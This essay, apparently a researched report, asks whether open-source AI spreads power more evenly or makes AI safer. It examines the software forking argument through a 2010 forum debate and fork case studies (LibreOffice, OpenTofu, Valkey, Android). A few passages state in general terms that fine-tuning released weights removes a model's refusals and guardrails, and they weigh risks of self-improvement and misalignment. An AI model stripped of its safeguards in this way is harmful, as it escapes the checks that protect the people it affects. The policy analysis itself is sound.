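# Does open-source AI spread power more evenly, or make AI safer, than proprietary AI?

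## The argument from forking and the objections to it

Open-source AI is AI that its developer publishes so that other people can run, change and share it. Proprietary AI stays on machines the developer controls, and others use it through an app or a paid connection. People were arguing about which spreads power more evenly, and which is safer, well before today's systems existed. These are separate questions, but people on both sides often treat an answer to one as if it settled the other.

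The case for openness comes from software. David Siegel (2026), a co-founder of the investment firm Two Sigma, recalls arguing with the programmer Richard Stallman, who held that anyone who uses a program should be free to see how it works, change it and share it. Siegel says he lost the argument, and Stallman's free software movement later became part of the foundation for open source. By 2008, Bill Hibbard had applied the idea to machines more intelligent than humans in *Open Source AI*. He argued that an open design would discourage corruption, let many people search for errors and encourage political cooperation. His evidence, which he called anecdotal, was his own experience of writing open-source software.

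Newer versions of the case focus on who controls AI. Andy Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, warns that a few private firms are coming to control who may do research on the most capable current models.

### The exchange of 2010

The dispute appears in compact form in the comments on "Best career models for doing research?", which Kaj Sotala posted on the forum LessWrong on 7 December 2010 (GreaterWrong, 2010). Some commenters discussed whether outsiders should accept private assurances of good conduct from the Singularity Institute, a small organisation that worked on safe machine intelligence. One commenter thought such assurances nearly worthless and said that publishing the code under a permissive licence was the traditional way for a group to signal that it would not keep the results of a programming effort for itself.

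The supporter of open source then made what has become the forking argument. They claimed that open source was more likely to lead to an even balance of power and less likely to leave a corrupt organisation in charge of the most advanced systems. An even balance meant that companies, states and individuals would share the ability to build, run, change and withdraw AI. As evidence, the supporter said that proprietary vendors seemed to have committed many of the software industry's worst abuses. They explained this by arguing that if the people running an open project behave unethically, others can copy it and make an ethical version, while customers of a closed project mostly have to take what its owners give them.

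A critic replied with the selection objection, which is that the supporter had the causality backwards. The critic accepted that makers of open-source software behave better, but said this is only because organisations that would abuse their users don't publish their code. The critic also raised a third-party harm objection about AI in particular, arguing that if somebody is already running an unethical AI, copying its code will not save anyone. Forking lets people have good software of their own, but it doesn't stop others from running software that harms them.

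The supporter answered both objections. On causality, the supporter argued that the mechanism was real whatever else was true, because an open licence lets customers lawfully leave an exploitative manufacturer for a better version, and the developers of LibreOffice had just done something similar. On harm from others, the supporter said that having good software of one's own "most certainly is a kind of defense", since it helps its owner anticipate attacks and build protection against them. The supporter thought the alternative was worse, because the harmful software runs on somebody else's server, its source is secret, copyright protects it, and the victim has nothing comparable to use in reply.

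Neither reply fully answers its objection. A mechanism can exist and still explain very little of the difference between open and closed makers. Owning the same tool as an attacker helps only where defending with it is about as easy as attacking with it, which is true of only some tools. But the critic never showed that forks restrain no one. Both sides made plausible arguments, but they offered only one example between them.

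### What a person who copies a model gets

Open-source software has a licence that lets anyone read, change and redistribute its source code. A fork is an independent version of a project that different people develop from a copy. For a fork to restrain an owner, somebody has to notice the abuse and have the legal right to copy the code, and the copy has to work without the owner's help. Enough people then have to maintain the new version, and users have to move to it. An owner who expects all of this may behave well without anyone forking the project, so the absence of forks is weak evidence about whether the possibility of forking restrains its owner.

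Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) describes a spectrum of openness. At one end are closed models such as Claude and ChatGPT, which users can query but whose inner workings the company keeps private. At the other end are open-source models, whose developers disclose information about the training data, the training code, and the resulting model. Open-weight models fall in between. Their developers let anyone download the weights, which are the numbers that determine how a model turns an input into an output, but don't release the methods that produced them. Most of what people loosely call open-source AI is only open-weight.

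An unwanted behaviour is harder to isolate in a model's weights than in source code, which matters to the forking argument. Suppose a phone app secretly sends its users' contacts to an advertiser. A programmer can find the instruction in the source code that does this, delete it, rebuild the app and confirm that it no longer sends them. Now suppose a language model steers its users towards a sponsor's products. Nobody wrote an instruction to do this. The model's weights are billions of numbers that started out random, and training adjusted them in tiny steps until the model's outputs fitted its examples. The tendency to favour the sponsor is spread across a great many of those weights, most of which also contribute to the model's grammar, arithmetic and other abilities.

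A developer can run or change such a model without understanding how it works. To run it, a computer converts text into numbers, multiplies and adds them with the weights, layer after layer, and produces a probability for each possible next fragment of text. To change it, a developer can use fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model at a small fraction of the original cost. The developer supplies examples of the wanted behaviour, and the software calculates the small change to each weight that would make that behaviour more likely, so the developer does not need to know what any single weight does.

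Weights can be read to some extent. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what the numbers inside a model compute, have traced some behaviours to particular internal structures, and AI models now help them with the work. But nobody can work out what a large model will do by reading its weights, as an auditor might by reading a program's code. People who suspect a model of misbehaviour have to test for it. After fine-tuning, they can only test again, because there is no deleted line of code to show that the fault is gone. Both rounds of testing may miss a fault that appears only in response to a rare phrase.

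Brookings argues that open systems can be the foundation for more secure ones because anyone can scrutinise them and they are easier to evaluate. This is right about testing. Someone with a copy of a model can run as many trials as they can pay for, record its internal activity while it runs, and know that no company will alter it halfway through. But trials only sample a model's behaviour, and the many minds Hibbard describes searching for errors have a harder job with weights than with source code. People who fork an open-weight model also lack the recipe for the next one, which limits how far they can develop the fork independently.

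### How selection alone can produce the record

The critic's point about causality is easiest to judge with made-up numbers. Suppose 100 organisations make software, and publishing code has no effect on how any of them behaves. Forty of them would exploit their users given the chance, and 4 of those 40 publish their code. Of the other 60, 30 publish theirs.

An observer will count 4 abusers among the 34 open makers (12%) and 36 among the 66 closed ones (55%). The open makers look far better, even though openness had no effect on abuse.

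Now let forking work. Say it stops half of the would-be abusers among the open makers, which would make it a rather good safeguard.

| Invented case | Open makers who abuse | Closed makers who abuse | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forks have no effect | 4 of 34 (12%) | 36 of 66 (55%) | 43 points |
| Forks stop half of the would-be abusers | 2 of 34 (6%) | 36 of 66 (55%) | 49 points |
| Forks stop all of them | 0 of 34 (0%) | 36 of 66 (55%) | 55 points |

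The gap between the two rates is 43 points with a useless safeguard, and it widens by 12 points with a perfect one. The ratio between the rates changes more, from about 4.6 to about 9.3 when forks stop half, but that whole change comes from two organisations out of 100, and no real survey of software makers could measure a difference that small.

The same observed figures, 12% against 55%, also fit the view that forking is a very strong safeguard. Suppose there was no selection, so that would-be abusers are as common among open makers as among closed ones. Then about 19 of the 34 open makers would exploit their users if they could, and forks must be stopping 15 of them. Forking could therefore be a very strong safeguard or a worthless one, and the supporter's evidence from the software industry can't show which, even if all of it is accurate.

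The example also shows that the benefit depends on who opens their code. If forks stop half of the would-be abusers among today's open makers, the total falls only from 40 abusers to 38. Persuading the 30 well-behaved closed makers to publish would leave the total at 38. If a law made every maker publish, and forks worked equally well on all of them, the total would fall to 20. Assuming that forks would work equally well is a strong assumption, because an organisation forced to publish has a strong incentive to do so in a form that nobody can use.

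Some would-be abusers keep their code closed for the same reasons as honest firms, such as protecting trade secrets, selling licences, or habit. But others may do so because an open licence would let their customers leave. Neither commenter raised this possibility, which favours the supporter. If so, the selection the critic describes is partly caused by the threat of forks, which deters would-be abusers from opening their code. The remark about signalling depends on something like this, because an open licence is a sign of good intentions only if granting one would put people with bad intentions at a disadvantage.

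### Cases that can separate the two explanations

More counting of open and closed makers won't help, then. What helps is a case in which selection could not have done the work.

One test is a project that changes hands after its code is open. The new owner has different motives from the people who chose to publish, so its character played no part in the decision. It also cannot recall the copies already in circulation. The same test applies when the owner stays but its incentives change, for example because investors want a return or rivals have begun to make money from the code. If selection is the whole explanation, such owners should treat their users about as badly, and for about as long, as owners of closed software do. If forking restrains them, either the owner should hold back or give way, or the developers should leave with a copy and the users should follow. A case in which developers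 fork but users stay counts against the forking argument, even though everyone had the legal right to leave.

These cases have weaknesses as evidence. A buyer who plans to extract more money from customers may look for a project that would be hard to fork. People also remember the forks that succeeded and forget the ones that failed within a year. A handful of famous forks can therefore show that forking sometimes works, but not how often.

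The other useful cases are those in which an abusive owner opened the code anyway. They are exceptions to the critic's rule that such organisations don't publish, and if there are many of them, the rule is wrong. They also test the safeguard, like the four open would-be abusers in the invented example. The owner had the motive and the licence gave users a way out, so we can look at what happened.

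Deciding what counts as such a trial takes some care. A post from the Open Source Initiative, which approves open-source licences, relays a complaint that some companies release software under an approved licence but deliberately cut off the community around it, for instance by refusing outside patches. The post argues more broadly that freedom is necessary but not sufficient, because plenty of free software has no value without the editors, developers and contributors needed to keep it going. A company that cuts off its community has granted the right to fork but withheld most of what a fork would need. If abuse then goes unchecked, the case is evidence against relying on a licence, but weaker evidence against forking, which was never fairly tested.

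There is also a bias in the opposite direction. Outsiders catch more of the misconduct in code they can read, so a list of known abuses will undercount those by closed makers. A clean record in a closed project is therefore weaker evidence than a scandal in an open one.

### Why even power and a safe outcome can come apart

All of these cases concern what an owner does to its own users. More successful forks would not answer the third-party harm objection, which concerns people who may never have used the software. A fork helps users who leave a bad project for a good copy, but it doesn't stop anyone who prefers the bad version from running it.

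Elsewhere in the 2010 thread, a critic made this point about artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI that can do most tasks as well as a human expert. Publishing an AGI's source code lets people launch it as well as inspect it for errors. Many parties, instead of one, then decide separately whether the safety measures are good enough, and the hastiest party's decision takes effect. The Future of Life Institute's *Should AI Be Open* similarly warns that "the most careless person in the world" would set the speed of AI research. But it also says that if progress is slow and AI is easy to control, openness keeps anyone from gaining too much power by having the only AI.

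Power can become more even while the outcome becomes less safe, as another example with invented figures shows. Suppose one company holds a dangerous system and has a 10% chance of misusing it. If 100 holders have the system instead, and each is ten times as careful, each has a 1% chance of misusing it. If they act independently, the chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Whether that is worse depends on how much damage a single misuse does. Many small incidents may well be preferable to one unchecked monopolist if the other 99 holders can contain the damage, but they can't help if it is irreversible. Much of the disagreement about open AI is over which of these situations a given model creates.

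The supporter in 2010 thought sharing code would equalise power by letting the many check the few, making it less likely that a disreputable organisation would draw far ahead and stay there. A critic replied that this holds only under four conditions, and gave a probability for each: no AI improves itself in a sudden leap (0.4); code-sharing binds everyone, so that no bad organisation can add secret refinements to the public code (0.2); competing AIs remain in a stable balance at every stage of their development (0.05); and no one can gain capability by letting an AI's goals become less stable (0.5). If the conditions were independent, the chance that all four hold would be 0.002, or one in 500. They surely aren't independent, since a stable balance is more likely without sudden leaps, but the joint probability can't exceed 0.05, the smallest of the four.

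The critic did not explain where any of these numbers came from, and the supporter disagreed with most of the analysis. But the supporter was more pessimistic than the critic about secret refinements, and fully expected some organisations to keep their code to themselves. The supporter also thought there would be a race whether or not the participants shared code. The concession about secrecy matters because an organisation that uses all the shared code and contributes none of its own is ahead of everyone who shares.

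In *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2016) responded to the worry that open-source AI would teach careless or malicious people to build dangerous systems. He expected the first human-level AI to need large-scale computing resources, and he hoped public opinion would be overwhelmingly against secret projects of that size. This is a fair reply when the secret is a design, because a design is of little use without a great many chips. It is much weaker for published weights, because the developer has already paid for the training, and running the finished model takes far less computing than training it did.

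The current form of the objection rests on that difference. In *Uncontained AGI Would Replace Humanity*, Anthony Aguirre (2025) argues that once AGI is widely released, whether deliberately or through a breach, any guardrails "would be as good as gone". The guardrails, or safeguards, are the training that makes a model refuse certain requests and the filters, monitoring and account bans around it. A company can apply all of these to a model on its own servers, but it can't ban people who run a released model on their own computers. The fine-tuning that lets those users remove an abusive habit from a model also works just as well for removing refusals.

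Openness can also fail to spread power, the benefit its supporters are surest of. Internet Policy Review's *AI as commons* notes that volunteers in the 1990s believed the free operating system GNU/Linux could democratise technology. It spread widely and now powers the largest technology corporations, but many of its contributors did not directly profit. Everyone had the same right to the code, but the corporations had the data centres and the customers. AI depends more on compute, the chips and running time that a model needs, than an operating system does, so people with equal access to a model's weights may still be very unequal in what they can do with them. This does not justify closed AI, since most people can neither run nor change a closed model, and Brookings is right that a market with only a few closed providers encourages them to capture their regulators.

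The 2010 supporter's last argument, that good software of one's own is a defence, has a modern version that is hard to reconcile with the first one. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* puts the best closed models about six months ahead of the best open-weight ones and expects the lead to last. It argues that if the closed models turn out trustworthy and the open ones dangerous, the closed models will have those six months to give warning and prepare a defence, and the defenders will keep an advantage afterwards. It also grants that nobody yet knows how to make AI reliably share human aims, so the assumption that the closed models will be trustworthy is a large one. The argument is a serious reason to worry less about open weights, but it depends on power being uneven, because the defence comes from the leading companies. An open model that caught up with them would spread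 power more widely and eliminate the six-month lead.

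## LibreOffice and later forks after an owner changed course

When the supporter in the 2010 thread cited LibreOffice, the fork was about ten weeks old and had not yet made its first full release. It is now one of the better tests of the forking argument, because one company opened the code and another alarmed the people who worked on it.

### From Sun to Oracle to LibreOffice

LibreOffice descends from StarOffice, a proprietary word processor and spreadsheet package from a German firm, Star Division. Sun Microsystems, an American computer maker, bought the firm in 1999 for $59.5 million. The lawyer Meeker, in *The Schisms of Open/Libre/Only Office*, repeats a report that the purchase cost Sun less than licensing Microsoft Office for its own staff. Sun announced in July 2000 that it would publish StarOffice's code, and the resulting OpenOffice.org 1.0 came out in May 2002. It soon became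 the usual free alternative to Microsoft Office on Linux.

Oracle, a database company, acquired OpenOffice.org when it bought Sun in January 2010. Meeker writes that Oracle then cut the number of developers. Techrights (2010) quoted the technology writer Glyn Moody, who complained of Oracle's "high-handed approach to open source" and expected people working on OpenOffice.org to become far warier of the company. Linux Magazine's *LibreOffice* described users and developers who disliked how both Sun and Oracle had managed the project. It also noted that the first LibreOffice test version was basically Go-oo, an existing variant of OpenOffice.org, under a new name.

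On 28 September 2010 a group of OpenOffice.org developers announced the Document Foundation, a new organisation to develop the suite independently. The foundation invited Oracle to join and to donate the OpenOffice.org brand, and chose the name LibreOffice while it waited for an answer. Canonical, Google, Novell and Red Hat supported it, according to LWN's *OpenOffice.org community members launch the Document Foundation*. OSNews' *OpenOffice Forked Into LibreOffice* quoted Sophie Gautier, a long-standing contributor, as saying the foundation freed the project from constraints imposed by "the commercial interests of a single company".

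LibreOffice was far from certain to succeed. eWeek's *OpenOffice.org Launches LibreOffice Suite to Break Free of Oracle* pointed out that Oracle employed many of the key developers, that parts of the suite relied on Oracle's Java technology, and that Microsoft had claimed OpenOffice.org violated its patents. It helped the foundation that companies could now pay for improvements without worrying about helping a competitor.

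LibreOffice quickly grew from fewer than 20 developers in late September 2010 to well over 100 by 25 January 2011, when The Document Foundation released LibreOffice 3.3, according to a timeline on OSNews. Oracle gave up on OpenOffice.org that April and on 1 June submitted the code to the Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. Apache said it had not sought the donation. Many people had hoped the code would go to The Document Foundation, but Edge (2011), in *Oracle donates OpenOffice.org to Apache*, thought this had never been likely, partly because of ill feeling.

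The donation still helped the fork, because Apache's licence lets other projects reuse its code on very easy terms. In its *Statement about Oracle's move to donate OpenOffice.org assets to the Apache Foundation* (2011), The Document Foundation welcomed features that it could now include in LibreOffice. But OpenOffice.org could not use LibreOffice's code, because LibreOffice's licences require people who distribute changed versions to share their changes on the same terms, and Apache's licensing rules don't allow code with that requirement. Italo Vignoli of The Document Foundation complained in Linux Today's *Oracle gives OpenOffice to Apache* that OpenOffice.org would therefore miss eight months of LibreOffice's work.

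Jonas Gamalielsson and Björn Lundell later compared the two communities in *Sustainability of Open Source software communities beyond a fork*. They judged, in a passage reprinted by the news site LWN, that LibreOffice had grown its communities more successfully, and that the choice of licence significantly affected a project's chances of attracting contributions. In Meeker's view, Apache OpenOffice ended with "a foundation holding a brand nobody wanted to develop". LibreOffice had a record 44.8 million downloads in 2025, according to Linuxiac's *LibreOffice Downloads Hit an All-Time High in 2025* (2026). Saunders reported in *LibreOffice project and community recap* (2026) that version 26.8 passed 9.4 million downloads in eight weeks. Downloads are a rough measure, since one person may download several versions and many Linux users get the suite with their operating system.

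### Why selection can't explain this case

The selection objection fails here because Sun decided to publish OpenOffice.org's source code almost ten years before Oracle owned the project. Oracle also probably did not pick the project for being hard to fork, since it acquired the suite along with the rest of Sun. If Sun had kept the code closed, the same developers could have resigned in protest but could not have taken the program with them.

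LibreOffice is good evidence that users can escape neglect by an owner, but only indirect evidence that they can escape exploitation. Oracle had cut jobs, and the developers feared worse, but they left before Oracle had done anything to users like the exploitation the supporter in 2010 had in mind. Oracle also didn't behave better under pressure. It kept the brand and then gave the project away.

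LibreOffice has since had its own dispute over control. In spring 2026 The Document Foundation revoked the membership of about 30 people affiliated with Collabora, a company that sells products based on LibreOffice. *Digging into drama at The Document Foundation* (Brockmeier, 2026) reported that Collabora's staff had written 43% of the previous year's patches. The removed members could still contribute code, but they could no longer vote for the board, whose election was overdue. The foundation said it had to act to keep its non-profit status, but it did not publish the audits it relied on. Thorsten Behrens, a Collabora employee and former board member, called the removals a power grab.

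Collabora responded by reducing its role in LibreOffice and concentrating on its own office suite. By July, Hall (2026) was comparing the new product with LibreOffice in *Collabora Office 26.04 Takes On Open Source's Office Disrupter Wannabes*. The open licence had again let unhappy developers leave with the code, but leaving Oracle had not settled who would control the project.

### Terraform and Redis

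In the more recent cases, the owner stayed but its incentives changed. A company that runs an open-source project often asks outside contributors for broad rights over the code they submit, which let it publish the next version under a stricter licence without anyone else's permission. A fork starts from the last open version.

HashiCorp did this on 10 August 2023 with Terraform, a program that companies use to set up and manage cloud computing. The new Business Source License let people read the code but restricted commercial use, which made it harder for other firms to use HashiCorp's software to compete with it. Critics published a manifesto asking the company to reverse the change, and more than 100 companies and 1,000 individuals supported it. On 25 August, the critics gave up on persuading HashiCorp and forked the project. The fork, OpenTofu, joined the Linux Foundation, a non-profit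 that hosts open-source projects on behalf of many companies.

Redis is a database that keeps information in memory so that other programs can fetch it quickly. Its owner, also called Redis, had written in 2018 that the project would always keep its permissive BSD licence. On 20 March 2024 the company moved the project to restrictive licences, saying that cloud providers were profiting from its work and making its business hard to sustain. Eight days later, developers who had contributed to Redis launched a fork called Valkey under the Linux Foundation, with public support from their employers.

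Foster (2024), in *The New Dynamics of Open Source*, counted who wrote the code before and after each split. HashiCorp's employees wrote 93% of the lines added to Terraform in the year before the licence change and 90% in the year after. None of OpenTofu's contributors had worked on Terraform before, so they had to learn the code from scratch. At Redis, by contrast, among people who made at least five changes, 12 outsiders made 54% of all changes in the last open year and six employees made 28%. In the six months after the new licence, no outsider made five or more changes to Redis, and most of the 12 went to Valkey.

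| | LibreOffice | OpenTofu | Valkey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's change | Oracle bought Sun, January 2010 | HashiCorp restricted the licence, August 2023 | Redis restricted the licence, March 2024 |
| Time until the fork | About eight months | 15 days | Eight days |
| Early developers | Over 100 within four months | 31 people at 11 organisations in the first year | 29 people at 10 companies in the first six months |
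| Link to the original | OpenOffice.org developers led it | No former Terraform contributors | 18 former Redis contributors |
| Owner's later decision | Gave the project to Apache, June 2011 | No return to an open licence by May 2026 | Returned to an open licence, May 2025 |

Redis only partly reversed its licence change. Version 8, released on 1 May 2025, was available under the AGPL, an open-source licence that requires anyone who offers a modified version as an online service to publish the changes. The old BSD licence had no such condition, so a cloud company that wants to keep its improvements private still has a reason to prefer Valkey.

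### What the successful forks had

An open licence gave all three groups the legal right to the code but not to the name, so each fork had to start with a name that users had never heard of. Forks can also lead to licence disputes. Meeker reports that when the cloud companies Nextcloud and IONOS forked OnlyOffice, a rival office suite, in March 2026, OnlyOffice's maker accused them of breaching the licence by removing its branding.

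A fork also needs people willing to do the work. Valkey had the easiest start because people who already knew the code moved to it together. OpenTofu's success is more surprising, and Foster takes it as evidence that a fork can succeed without the original contributors. It needed companies that would pay newcomers instead. Three of them, Spacelift, Env0 and Scalr, wrote about 80% of the lines added in its first year. All three sell services for managing Terraform, so the new licence threatened their business.

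LibreOffice also relies on paid developers for most of its code changes. Volunteers were 77% of the 297 people who changed its code in the year to September 2026, but they made only 22% of the changes, according to *State of the Project* (Vignoli, 2026). Eleven developers at The Document Foundation made 41%, and employees of seven companies made the other 37%. Donations, which totaled nearly €2 million in 2025, help pay the foundation's developers. Forking an AI model, as one company did with DeepSeek-R1, requires paying for compute as well as developers.

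The last requirement is that users can switch easily. Every major Linux distribution adopted LibreOffice almost immediately, Meeker writes, so many people changed office suites just by updating their computers. Valkey began as a copy of Redis 7.2.4, so programs written for Redis could use it with little or no change. Contracts can make switching hard even when the code is free, as they did for makers of Android phones.

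### How often forks survive

Famous forks are a biased sample, so a larger sample is useful. Robles and González-Barahona (2012), in *A Comprehensive Study of Software Forks*, found 220 forks through the English Wikipedia and checked in 2011 whether developers were still working on each fork and its original. Developers were still working on both in 43.6% of cases, only the fork in 29.8%, only the original in 13.8%, and neither in 8.7%. In another 3.2%, the two had merged again. Overall, developers were still working on about 73% of the forks.

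That figure is encouraging, but forks that appear in Wikipedia have usually had some success already. Many were responses to an original that was dying anyway. Excluding those cases, 21 originals and 30 forks had died. Most of the 220 forks had nothing to do with a badly behaved owner. Technical disagreements were the most common reason, at 27.3%, while 13.2% of the forks, including LibreOffice, came from people who wanted the community to have more say.

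*How Has Forking Changed in the Last 20 Years?* (Zhou, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2020) used a much larger sample from GitHub, the main website for sharing code. Most of GitHub's 47 million forks are temporary copies that people make to suggest a change, so the researchers wrote a program to pick out the independent projects, and found 15,306. In 47.6% of these the fork outlived the original, and in another 8.8% both stayed active. The remaining 43.6% became inactive. These figures somewhat overstate how well forks do, because the program ignored any that fewer than three people had marked as interesting.

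The right to copy a project's code may achieve little by itself, as abandoned projects show. *Why Modern Open Source Projects Fail* (2017) examined the forks of failed GitHub projects. The median project had 400 forks, but most projects' best-known fork was not popular at all, and developers rarely used a fork to continue the work.

A fork can also be abandoned after users have come to rely on it. *Mind the Gap* (2026) describes a flaw in a family of programs for unpacking archive files that could let an attacker run code on other people's computers. The most widely used fork, tokio-tar, effectively had no maintainers left and would not be fixed. A newer fork was fixed, but users had to find out about it and switch. Spreading control over many copies makes software less safe in this respect, because no one can repair all of them at once.

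However, a fork can restrain an owner without surviving, so survival is an imperfect measure of that restraint. Zhou and colleagues recall that when developers split libc from glibc, a basic component of Linux systems, the maintainers of glibc improved it to win users back, and the fork died. Users got better software, though the fork counts as a failure in the statistics. Similarly, io.js merged back into Node.js, a popular programming tool, after the two sides resolved their dispute.

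### Who gained from the licence forks

HashiCorp and Redis changed their licences mainly to stop other companies from selling services based on their code, not to restrict ordinary users. Elastic had the same aim when it restricted its search engine, Elasticsearch, in February 2021. Amazon was selling Elasticsearch as a service at the time, and it launched a fork, OpenSearch, that April so that it could continue.

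The OpenSearch and Valkey forks protected some of the world's largest companies from much smaller ones. Amazon owned OpenSearch until September 2024, when it handed the project to the Linux Foundation. In the year before the handover, Amazon's most active employees wrote 63% of the added lines, according to Foster. Valkey has a wider base of developers, but 21 of its 29 early developers worked for Amazon, Google, Huawei, Alibaba or Tencent, all of which sell cloud services.

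Whether power became more even depends on what one counts. No single company can change Valkey's terms any longer, and anyone may run the program without paying Amazon or Redis, which is a real gain for small users. But Redis lost its outside contributors to firms that can earn far more from the software than it can, and the complaint that cloud providers take more from open source than they give back was fair. The supporter in 2010 pictured customers escaping from a powerful vendor. In these cases the most powerful customers escaped first, and the others benefited because the forks were open too.

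### Whether the threat alone restrains owners

Past forks can't show how often the possibility of a fork restrained an owner. *Perspectives on Code Forking and Sustainability in Open Source Software* calls this possibility an "invisible hand of sustainability", and Nyman and Lindman (2013) describe it as a safeguard against unfavourable actions by corporations and project leaders. Both accounts of the incentive are plausible, but testing them requires evidence that owners respond to it.

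Several of the 18 developers whom Zhou and colleagues interviewed said they tried to avoid forks, for instance by answering complaints promptly and making an honest effort to accept other people's changes. But most of the interviewees had made forks themselves, and few had much in common with a company under pressure from investors.

The most useful data on companies comes from *Why Memory Components Fail* (Dmitrenko, 2026), which tracked 105 database, infrastructure and AI-tool projects from 2018 to May 2026. In 25 of them, the owner restricted a licence, moved features into a paid product, abandoned the open version or otherwise narrowed what users got. The sample favours commercially visible projects, so the overall rate of 24% is a poor guide to open source in general, but the differences within the sample are striking.

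Of the 50 projects under a single company with venture-capital funding, 23 had at least one such change (46%). Of the 40 that belonged to a neutral foundation and had no venture-backed company in charge, one did (2.5%). Users of nearly all the projects had a legal right to fork, so that right can't explain the gap. Control over the terms explains it better, since none of the 43 foundation projects moved to a restrictive licence. Venture capitalists may also seek out projects that would have become restrictive anyway, as Dmitrenko acknowledges.

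These results weaken both sides of the 2010 argument. If nearly half of the venture-funded companies that published their code later took something back, then publishing code is a poor sign that a company will keep behaving well, and the critic was wrong to treat open makers as a well-behaved group. The threat of a fork also failed to stop those companies.

The order of events also suggests that visible forks did little to deter owners from restricting their software. Dmitrenko counted about 2.7 harmful changes a year in 2018–2020 and 4.2 a year in the latest period, although the number should have fallen after Amazon forked Elasticsearch in 2021 if forks frightened owners. HashiCorp restricted Terraform two years after Amazon's fork, and Redis restricted its own software seven months after OpenTofu appeared. Redis should have been the easiest to deter, because outsiders did so much of its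 work and clearly could continue without it. Forks may still have had some deterrent effect, since competition from cloud companies may have been growing faster than the fear of forks, but any effect was too small to reverse the trend.

Owners may also have judged correctly that a fork was unlikely. Foster counted about 18 projects that companies had moved to non-open licences since 2018 and found lasting forks of only five, all after licence changes by Elastic, HashiCorp or Redis.

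There is better evidence that forks can put pressure on owners after they restrict a licence. Elastic restored an open licence in August 2024, more than three years after its change, and Redis did so after 13 months. Both faced well-funded forks. HashiCorp faced one too but did not restore an open licence, even after IBM completed its purchase of the company in February 2025. HashiCorp had also lost almost no contributors. Another possible reason Elastic and Redis reversed course is that the restrictions didn't pay. The analyst firm RedMonk, whose work Foster cites, found no evidence that relicensing improved companies' financial results.

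Two owners backed down before a restriction took hold. In 2019 the maintainer of Caddy, a program for running websites, tried to require commercial licences for official ready-to-use copies, but dropped the plan within months under pressure from users. In April 2025 the company Synadia tried to take its messaging system, NATS, out of a foundation and restrict the licence. The foundation held the trademark, so Synadia would have had to give up the name, and it settled by keeping the core open and selling a separate product. Caddy is the better example of the threat of a fork working, because the foundation's rules restrained Synadia, although Caddy's users also had means of pressure other than forking.

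Stronger evidence would have to come from inside companies, such as board papers showing that managers dropped a restriction because they expected customers to fork the code and leave. Without such papers, researchers could compare companies that have similar funding and competitors but differ in whether they have many capable outside contributors or none. If fear of forks matters, the companies with capable outsiders should restrict their licences less often. A fair test would also need to include proprietary vendors. Dmitrenko's 24% measures how often users lost some of what an open project had given them, and customers of a closed product may never have had those rights.

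## Android as open-source code under one company's control

HashiCorp and Redis gave up their open licences to hold off competitors. Google has not had to do the same with Android, the operating system on most of the world's smartphones, because the code it publishes is only part of what a phone needs. European courts have found that Google used the closed part to break competition law. Android is therefore a large exception to the critic's rule that abusive organisations don't publish their code.

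Google bought Android's original developer in 2005 and released the system under the permissive Apache licence in 2008. By July 2018 about 80% of smart mobile devices in Europe and worldwide ran on it, according to the European Commission's *Antitrust* (2018). Its share of operating systems that phone makers can license was above 95% outside China. That figure excludes iOS, which Apple keeps for its own phones.

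### The open and closed parts

The Android Open Source Project publishes the basic operating system, which runs the phone's hardware and starts its apps. Google keeps its own apps closed, including the Play Store, Search, Maps, Gmail and the Chrome browser. It also keeps Google Play Services closed. This program runs in the background and gives other companies' apps functions such as location and notifications.

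Suppose a taxi company writes an Android app and saves months of work by using functions in Google Play Services to find the customer and announce the driver's arrival. On a phone running a fork of Android without Play Services, neither function works, even though the fork runs all the open code correctly. The company could write a second version of the app, but it doesn't because few people own the phone. People then avoid the phone because it lacks the apps they use.

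The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Second Chamber)* (2026) records that the technical gap between Google's closed functions and the open code widened throughout the years the case covered. The Play Store was even harder to do without. It accounted for more than 90% of app downloads on Android devices outside China, and phone makers told the European Commission that they needed it, partly because users could not lawfully download it themselves.

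Google used contracts to turn this dependence into control. To install the Play Store on its phones, a maker had to sign an anti-fragmentation agreement, which covered every Android-based device the maker sold, including those without Google apps. A company with 30 ordinary Android models could not add one that ran an unapproved fork without risking the loss of the Play Store on the other 30.

In May 2010 Dan Morrill, a manager on the Android team, wrote in an internal email that Google was using compatibility "as a club" to get phone makers to do what it wanted. BetaNews' *Internal emails show Google's tight control over Android* (2011) reported that the email came out in a lawsuit by Skyhook, a location company that accused Google of pressing Motorola to drop its service. One manager's email is weak evidence of company policy, but the General Court, the EU's lower court, later concluded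 from Google's statements and internal documents that the agreements were meant to limit the market for incompatible forks.

### Acer, Alibaba and Amazon

In September 2012, the Taiwanese company Acer cancelled the launch of a phone in China that ran Aliyun, an operating system from the Chinese internet company Alibaba. Some journalists were already on their way to the launch, according to Android Central's *Acer forced to halt device launch over Android compliance*. The Next Web's *Google forced Android partner Acer to cancel joint smartphone launch, Alibaba claims* (2012) reported Alibaba's claim that Google had threatened to cancel Acer's Android licence. About 90% of Acer's phones ran Android, so launching this one model would have risked nearly its whole phone business.

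Google said Acer was free to sell the Aliyun phone but would then have to leave the Open Handset Alliance, whose members had promised to build only compatible Android devices. Alibaba replied that Aliyun was a separate Linux-based system, not a version of Android, though it could run some Android apps. Alibaba also found it ironic that a company that talked about openness was defending a closed ecosystem. This account comes from *Acer-Aliyun Phone Launch Delayed After Google Pressure (Updated)* on Alizila, Alibaba's own news site, which also printed Google's statement. If Alibaba was right about the code, Google was putting pressure on a rival system as well as on forks of Android.

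Amazon had more success because it had less to lose. It was not a member of the alliance and did not depend on Google's apps, so it could build Fire OS from Android's open code and sell it on its own tablets and TV sticks. It had much more trouble getting Fire OS onto other companies' devices. Six of the largest phone makers refused, telling Amazon that such a deal would clearly breach their agreements with Google. Forking Android was therefore practical for a company that could pay for the software, the hardware and an app store by itself, which very few companies can do.

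### The European Commission's case

The Commission decided on 18 July 2018 that Google had broken EU competition law in three ways. It had required phone makers to install Google Search and Chrome if they wanted the Play Store. It had paid some large makers and mobile networks not to install rival search apps on any of their Android devices. And it had stopped makers that wanted its apps from selling "even a single" device running an unapproved Android fork. The Commission fined Google €4.34 billion, then the largest fine any European competition authority had imposed, and gave it 90 days to stop.

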